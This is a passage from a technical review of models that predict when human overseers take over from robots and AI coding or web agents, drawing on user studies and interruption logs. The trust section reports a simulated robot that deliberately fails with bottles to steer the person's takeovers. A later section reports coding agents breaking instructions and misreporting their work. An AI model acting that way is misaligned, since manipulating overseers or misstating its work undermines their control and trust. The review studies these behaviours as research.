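| 2 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 28% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 72% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The curve describes a single moderately strict, moderately noisy overseer, which matches neither of the real ones. At a gap of 3, it predicts a takeover 72% of the time, but the strict overseer always takes over and the lenient one never does. It also treats successive steps as independent. If the same overseer watches two steps with a gap of 3, the curve predicts an 8% chance of no takeover at either step. The true chance is 50%, because the lenient overseer is on duty half the time.

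With many overseers, the pooled curve becomes genuinely smooth. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use an approximation for logistic choices when the difference in value between two options is uncertain. If that difference has a normal distribution with standard deviation s, averaging over it gives a flatter logistic curve with steepness

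β/√(1 + 3β²s²/π²)

The same formula works for overseers who share a β but have normally distributed thresholds. If every overseer has a β of 4 and the thresholds have a standard deviation of 1, the pooled curve has a steepness of only about 1.7. A learner that used this pooled steepness as the β for any one overseer would assume too much noise.

Giving each person a separate β would not help the model fit the log of the strict and lenient overseers, since both have the same infinitely steep curve. Each would need a separate threshold. If two overseers share the same values, their takeovers determine the ratio of their β values but not either value alone. For example, if Ann takes over 73% of the time at a point 1 unit past her threshold and Carol takes over 62% of the time at a point 1 unit past hers, Ann's β is twice Carol's, whatever the size of the unit.

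### Ways to estimate β

The most direct method is to calibrate on a task in which every value is known, such as a simulator with a stated price for each broken tumbler. An engineer gives the overseer this task and fits c and β to the takeovers. If β is 1, the standard error of its estimate would be about 0.34 after 20 steps and about 0.15 after 100, even if the engineer already knows c and chooses the most informative gaps.

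Calibration works only if the person adopts the reward function the engineer gives them, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult to achieve. The fitted β also may not carry over to other tasks. In their simulations, it stayed similar across reward functions for shortsighted people but varied widely for optimistic people.

An error in a calibrated β causes an error in the values computed with it. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) estimates a separate β for each person from comparisons, then divides that person's fitted values by that β to return them to their original scale. If the estimate is 20% too high, the values are about 17% too small.

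Without calibration, the learner could try to infer both the values and the whole model of the person from the same log. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that this is impossible if the learner relies only on choosing the simplest combined explanation. Inferring only β is much easier, provided something else fixes the scale. Korkmaz and Bıyık set MILE's noise scale by hand for each task, but MILE could in principle estimate it this way.

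A learner that is uncertain about β can average over several values. In the example with four trips along the edge path, suppose it starts with equal probability on β values of 0.1, 1 and 10. For each tumbler, it averages the probability of the log over the three values. After three takeovers, the odds are 10 to 1 for glass, almost the same as with the correct β. After the fourth trip, which has no takeover, they are 1.7 to 1 for glass. β = 10 makes the full log so improbable that it hardly affects the average, so the odds do not shift sharply toward plastic.

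Averaging protects the learner only against the possibilities it includes, so the average should also cover different lapse rates, because the overseer may have been looking at a phone on the fourth trip.

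## Which model best predicts when people take over?

A simulated overseer takes over according to a formula its designer chose, so simulations can't show which formula describes people. The closest to a direct test is the user study behind Q-OIL, in which Teegavarapu and colleagues compared three models on the same human takeovers. The most accurate model uses the robot's recent progress rather than how bad its latest action is. It still misses about two in five takeovers, and most of the takeovers it predicts are false alarms.

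### Stalled progress in the Q-OIL study

Eight people with experience operating robots remotely each supervised a simulated arm on three object-handling tasks. They watched two camera views while the arm learned, and could take over with a 3D mouse. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 steps, and the participants were in control for about 40,000 of them.

To score these steps, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate reference policy for each task. Q\*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the reference policy, and V\*(s) is the value of following that policy from state s. The robot earns a reward only when it completes the task, so V\* is roughly γⁿ when the goal is n steps away.

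They first divided the value of the robot's action by the value of the best action in the same state. This ratio was nearly the same whether or not the person took over. They then measured progress over the last k steps, V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ). For every participant and every task, progress was lower before takeovers than at other times. In the runs they plot, people step in after the value has levelled off or dropped.

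The resulting model has a threshold δ on progress and a constant chance of takeover on each side of it:

- P(takeover) = p₁ if V\*(sₜ) − V\*(sₜ₋ₖ) < δ
- P(takeover) = p₂ otherwise

The researchers tried every k from 1 to 32 and values of δ from −0.5 to 0.5, and used the same setting for all participants and tasks.

The table compares this model with one that predicts a takeover when an action is poor and one that predicts takeovers at random at the human rate. Precision is the share of a model's predicted takeovers that coincide with real ones, and recall is the share of real takeovers that the model predicts. The last column can be calculated from the other two because the random model's precision implies that takeovers made up about 8.4% of the steps.

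| Model | Precision | Recall | Takeover rate at steps without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.084 | 0.084 | 8.4% |
| Poor action | 0.114 | 0.449 | 6.9% |
| Stalled progress | 0.175 | 0.606 | 4.6% |

People took over at 17.5% of the steps that the progress model classifies as stalled and at 4.6% of the others. A takeover is therefore evidence of a stall with a likelihood ratio of 3.8 to 1, much weaker than the 19 to 1 implied by the 95% hit rate that Luo and colleagues give their simulated overseers. A single step without a takeover is only weak evidence against a stall, at about 1.2 to 1.

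Some of the low precision probably comes from timing. If the robot stalls for ten steps and the person takes over on the tenth, a model that predicts a takeover at every step gets one hit and nine false alarms, even though it correctly flagged the stall.

### Progress and the value gap

These results might seem to refute the value gap, but progress and the gap are closely related. Suppose there is no randomness and the only reward comes at the end. Taking the reference policy's action as the overseer's, the value gap before the goal is

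Δₜ = V\*(sₜ) − γV\*(sₜ₊₁)

which rearranges to

V\*(sₜ₊₁) − V\*(sₜ) = (1 − γ)V\*(sₜ₊₁) − Δₜ

The left side is one step of progress. Summed over the last k steps, progress equals a growth term minus the sum of the last k value gaps, so a stall is an accumulation of small gaps.

If a robot hangs motionless 50 steps from the goal and γ = 0.99, the state is worth 0.605. Each idle step has a gap of only 0.006, so its action ratio is 0.99, compared with 1 for a perfect action. A noisy value estimate could easily hide that difference. Over 16 idle steps, the gaps add up to about 0.1. A perfect robot would have raised the value from 0.605 to 0.711 in the same number of steps.

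Each gap is small because Q\* is calculated as if a competent policy takes over at the next step. A person watching a stuck robot has no reason to assume that. The study is therefore evidence against a threshold on the gap at a single step, but is compatible with a threshold on gaps summed over time. Zhu and colleagues' model and MAVRL already use such sums.

### Reasons for caution

According to the paper, participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or "making insufficient progress". If the experimenters told them to do this, the study partly measures how well people follow an instruction, and that instruction favors the model that predicted best.

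Teegavarapu and colleagues also say that they tuned and tested the progress model on held-out data, but they don't say whether they used different data for each. With so few settings and so many steps, overfitting is unlikely to explain the whole advantage. A bigger worry is that they seem to have tuned only the progress model, so the competing model may have had a badly chosen threshold.

The values come from the reference policy, not from the participants, and by its standard the participants' corrections were poor. Actions during takeovers implied 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for human demonstrations. Depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52–70% of corrections. Some of this was surely clumsiness. But a participant may also have wanted to grasp an object from the left when the reference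 policy had learned to grasp it from the right. The participant could then have seen a large gap when the computed gap was small or negative.

Eight people is also a small sample, and all of them already knew how to operate robots.

### Six algorithms in the same order

An engineer may care more about whether a simulated overseer identifies the learning methods that will work with people than about whether it predicts each takeover. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four participants supervise six methods on two tasks, for 48 runs. The methods were Q-OIL, Q-OIL without its imitation term, HG-DAgger, RLIF, HIL (which adds human corrections to the data for ordinary reinforcement learning), and a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning.

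They then repeated the training with simulated overseers. Each used one of the three models to decide when to take over and a mediocre policy to decide how to act afterwards. With the progress model, the six methods ranked in the same order as with people, a rank correlation of 1.0. The other two models matched the ranking with people less closely. Random takeovers made HIL look better than it had with people, and takeovers triggered by poor actions did the same for HG-DAgger.

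Six methods can finish in 720 orders, so a perfect match is unlikely to be pure luck. But any reasonable simulator should get much of the order right, and swapping two adjacent methods lowers the correlation only to 0.94. HIL and RLIF both failed to learn in the time available with real people, so chance may have decided which came last. The test is decent evidence that the choice of overseer model can change which algorithm looks best, but weaker evidence that this particular model is right.

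### Takeovers that depend on trust

In the Q-OIL study, the overseer's reaction depends on the recent past, but an overseer's reaction can also depend on everything they have seen the robot do. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), people watched a robot clear three plastic bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table. As the robot reached for each object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object themselves.

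A takeover was always worth 0 points. If b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed, r_S the reward for success and r_F the reward for failure, their model is

P(takeover) = 1/(1 + exp(b·r_S + (1 − b)·r_F))

This is a logistic model with a steepness of 1 and no separate threshold. The last two columns of the table apply it to two example beliefs.

| Object | Reward for success | Reward for failure | Takeover rate if b = 0.6 | Takeover rate if b = 0.9 |
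|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 35% | 29% |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 60% | 20% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 86% | 14% |

A change in belief that hardly matters for a bottle turns a probable takeover of the glass into an improbable one.

Chen and colleagues fitted two versions to data from 222 people who watched videos online and rated their trust in the robot after every object. In one version b is fixed for each object, and in the other it rises with trust. The trust-dependent version fits better, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40, which makes the observed choices about 21 times as probable. But it needs at least one extra parameter per object. The Akaike criterion, a common correction for extra parameters, subtracts one unit of log-likelihood per parameter, which cancels almost all of the advantage.

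The experiments are more convincing than the fit. In one condition, the robot began with the glass. In the other, it used the trust model to plan its order, starting with the bottles and leaving the glass until last. It dropped nothing in either condition. Among 201 people online, the bottles-first order reduced takeovers by 31% for the glass and 54% for the can. Among 20 people in a room with a real robot, it reduced them by 71% for the glass and eliminated them for the can.

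The robot handled the glass equally well in both conditions, but the overseer's estimate of the action's value changed. A learner that assumed one fixed intervention model would therefore wrongly infer from the glass-first log that its way of carrying glasses was worse. A value-based model can represent this change if it includes the overseer's beliefs about the robot, as the mental model in MILE does, and updates them as the overseer watches.

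Early takeovers can also lead to more takeovers, because someone who always grabs the glass never sees the robot carry it safely. In the fitted model, trust rises when the person lets the robot continue and it succeeds, but stays level or falls slightly when the person takes over.

The earlier study that Wang and colleagues cite shows that more trust doesn't always mean later takeovers. People may expect more of a robot that appears competent.

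A robot that models trust can also manipulate it. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time and could fail on purpose. If the person let it pick up the can, the robot inferred that they trusted it too much. It then deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would take over when it reached for the glass.

### Parents and hockey clothes

In *When Bayesians take over*, Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) studied when parents step in rather than let a child struggle. They asked 60 parents to sit beside their four- or five-year-old while the child put on hockey clothes, and recorded which of the 11 parts of the job, such as fastening a strap on a shin guard, the parent did for the child. They estimated each part's difficulty from how long it took 20 other children. Beforehand, half of the parents read a note saying that getting dressed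 teaches children useful skills, and the other half read a note that did not mention learning.

Parents took over more on harder parts, when they thought their child was less capable, and when the note had not mentioned learning. Difficulty had a large effect on parents who thought their child was unskilled, but no measurable effect on those who thought their child was highly skilled.

Parents rated their child's ability after the session, which weakens this evidence. A parent who had just fastened most of the straps may have given a lower rating for that reason, so the link between belief and takeover may exist partly because taking over lowered the ratings. The note is better evidence because the researchers assigned it at random.

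In the model that Shachnai and colleagues propose, the parent is unsure how likely the child is to succeed in the next second, and lowers the estimate after every second without success. Waiting has a small cost per second, and the child's success is worth more than a takeover. If a takeover is worth 0, as in their fitted version, the best policy is a sharp rule, which is to take over once

(estimated chance of success in the next second) × (value of the child's success) < (cost of one second)

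Although the parent's decision has no random component, the takeover rate rises gradually with difficulty because the child sometimes finishes before the parent steps in. If the true chance of success is p per second and the parent waits t seconds, the probability of a takeover is (1 − p)ᵗ. For a parent who always waits ten seconds, the takeover rate is 35% for a task that takes children ten seconds on average, 60% for a 20-second task and 78% for a 40-second task.

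The full model reproduced the main patterns in the data, but versions without difficulty or the parents' beliefs did not. The full model has only two free parameters, but the researchers fitted them to the same data. One parameter makes the child's success worth 21 times as much with the learning note as without it, which seems too large an effect for a few lines of text.

The comparison with machines is limited because few people would let a robot struggle so that it can feel proud. But someone training a robot may also let it struggle so that it can learn. That person would look tolerant or inattentive in a log that records only the quality of the robot's actions.

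### A step or a curve

The parental model shows why a smooth plot of takeover rates does not establish that a person's own rule is smooth. The progress model's success does not establish that the rule is a sharp threshold either. That model is a threshold rule with fixed error rates, and Teegavarapu and colleagues compared it with rules that use other quantities, not with a logistic or probit curve on the same quantity. Their result is therefore better evidence of what overseers judge than of how sharply they react to it.

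None of the four groups (Teegavarapu and colleagues, Korkmaz and Bıyık, Chen and colleagues, and Shachnai and colleagues) fit both a step and a smooth curve to the same quantity in the same people. There may be no published study that does.

The Q-OIL data could support such a comparison. An analyst could group the steps by recent progress and plot the takeover rate separately for each participant, since pooling participants would hide any sharp individual thresholds. The fixed-error model predicts the same takeover rate after a slight stall as after a rapid loss of ground, while a logistic model predicts a higher rate after the rapid loss.

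### When people interrupt software agents

Programmers now supervise AI agents that edit files and run commands. Logs of this work are far larger than those of any robot study, but nobody can compute a true value for each action. Interrupting an agent while it is working is a takeover in the usual sense.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its programming agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users.

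Interruptions did not become rarer with experience, as they should have if experience simply increased trust and trust reduced takeovers. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it happens and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The same standard for stepping in would therefore produce different takeover rates depending on how users supervise. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks. Longer turns could contribute too, since a user who interrupts 5% of turns would interrupt nearly 10% if turns lasted twice as long and the chance of interrupting per minute stayed the same.

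Anthropic also had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. These were the most common:

| Reason for the interruption | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to do the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

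The second reason fits the progress model well. The last three, which make up 19% of interruptions, don't necessarily reflect a mistake by the agent. RLIF would penalize the agent's last action in all of these cases, even when it had just given the user everything they needed.

#### Objections that come after the turn

In *SWE-chat*, users often objected to an agent's work even when they hadn't interrupted it. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. After another 45.7% of turns, they let the agent finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. So users objected after just under half of the turns they didn't interrupt.

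A learner that treated every uninterrupted turn as approved would be wrong about nearly half of them. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, which leaves little time to read what the agent is doing, and a bad edit is often easy to undo afterwards, so tolerance probably doesn't explain why most of these users didn't interrupt. Someone overseeing a robot that is handling a wine glass can't wait for the end of the turn as these users could.

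Interruption rates also don't reflect some kinds of harm. When agents wrote nearly all of the code, it contained about three times as many newly introduced security flaws per line as code that people and agents wrote together. Yet interruption rates stayed between 3.5% and 5.2% across the ways of working. Users can't react to flaws they don't notice, so takeovers would provide a learner with little information about these flaws.

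#### Broken instructions

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined what developers object to. They used a language model to find 16,118 episodes of pushback in 20,574 sessions. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38% of episodes, misread what the developer wanted in 27%, misreported its own work in 23% and produced faulty code in only 18%. An episode could fall into more than one category.

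A value function that measures only whether the program works would miss many of these objections. If a developer asks for a minimal change and the agent correctly rewrites three files, the tests pass and the computed gap is zero, even though the gap is not zero for the developer. The value function in an intervention model therefore has to measure whether the agent followed instructions and stayed within scope, as well as whether the program works. Tang and colleagues could see only objections that developers typed, so their data leave out anyone who fixed the code without commenting.

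Developers describe their own behavior similarly. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, mainly when it departed from the intent, scope or direction of the task. Asked when an agent should pause and check with them, 65% chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code. That answer is about an action's stakes rather than its quality, and many such changes would presumably be fine.

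#### Predicting interventions on the web

Guo and colleagues tried to predict interventions without calculating any values. They gave language models the history of a web task, the current page and the agent's proposed action, and asked whether the user would step in. The table gives results on 251 test steps. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, calculated here for the steps with an intervention.

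| Predictor | Accuracy | F1 for interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no intervention | 85% | 0 |
| Always predict an intervention | 15% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 27B, trained on users' logs | 85% | 0.30 |

The best model barely beats the rule that predicts an intervention at every step. On the same measure, the progress model in the Q-OIL robot study scores about 0.27, compared with 0.15 for always predicting an intervention. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and interventions were rarer in the robot study. The language models in this test are old, and there were only about 1,250 training steps, so newer models with more data might do considerably better.

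Some of the remaining difficulty comes from differences between users. Guo and colleagues trained further versions on separate groups of users, and most versions predicted their own group best. The exception was the group that stepped in rarely, usually late in a task, and then kept control. The version trained on the "hands-on" group predicted these users better, probably because their own logs contained only 11 intervention steps.

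The users' explanations suggest why the agent's proposed action is often not enough to predict a takeover. Some had never said which brand of toothpaste they wanted, and didn't realize the brand mattered until the agent chose one. Others took over for a captcha or an awkward menu because they could handle it more easily than the agent. A value gap can represent both cases, but in the first, the agent could not have calculated the gap beforehand because the user's preference became clear only during the task.
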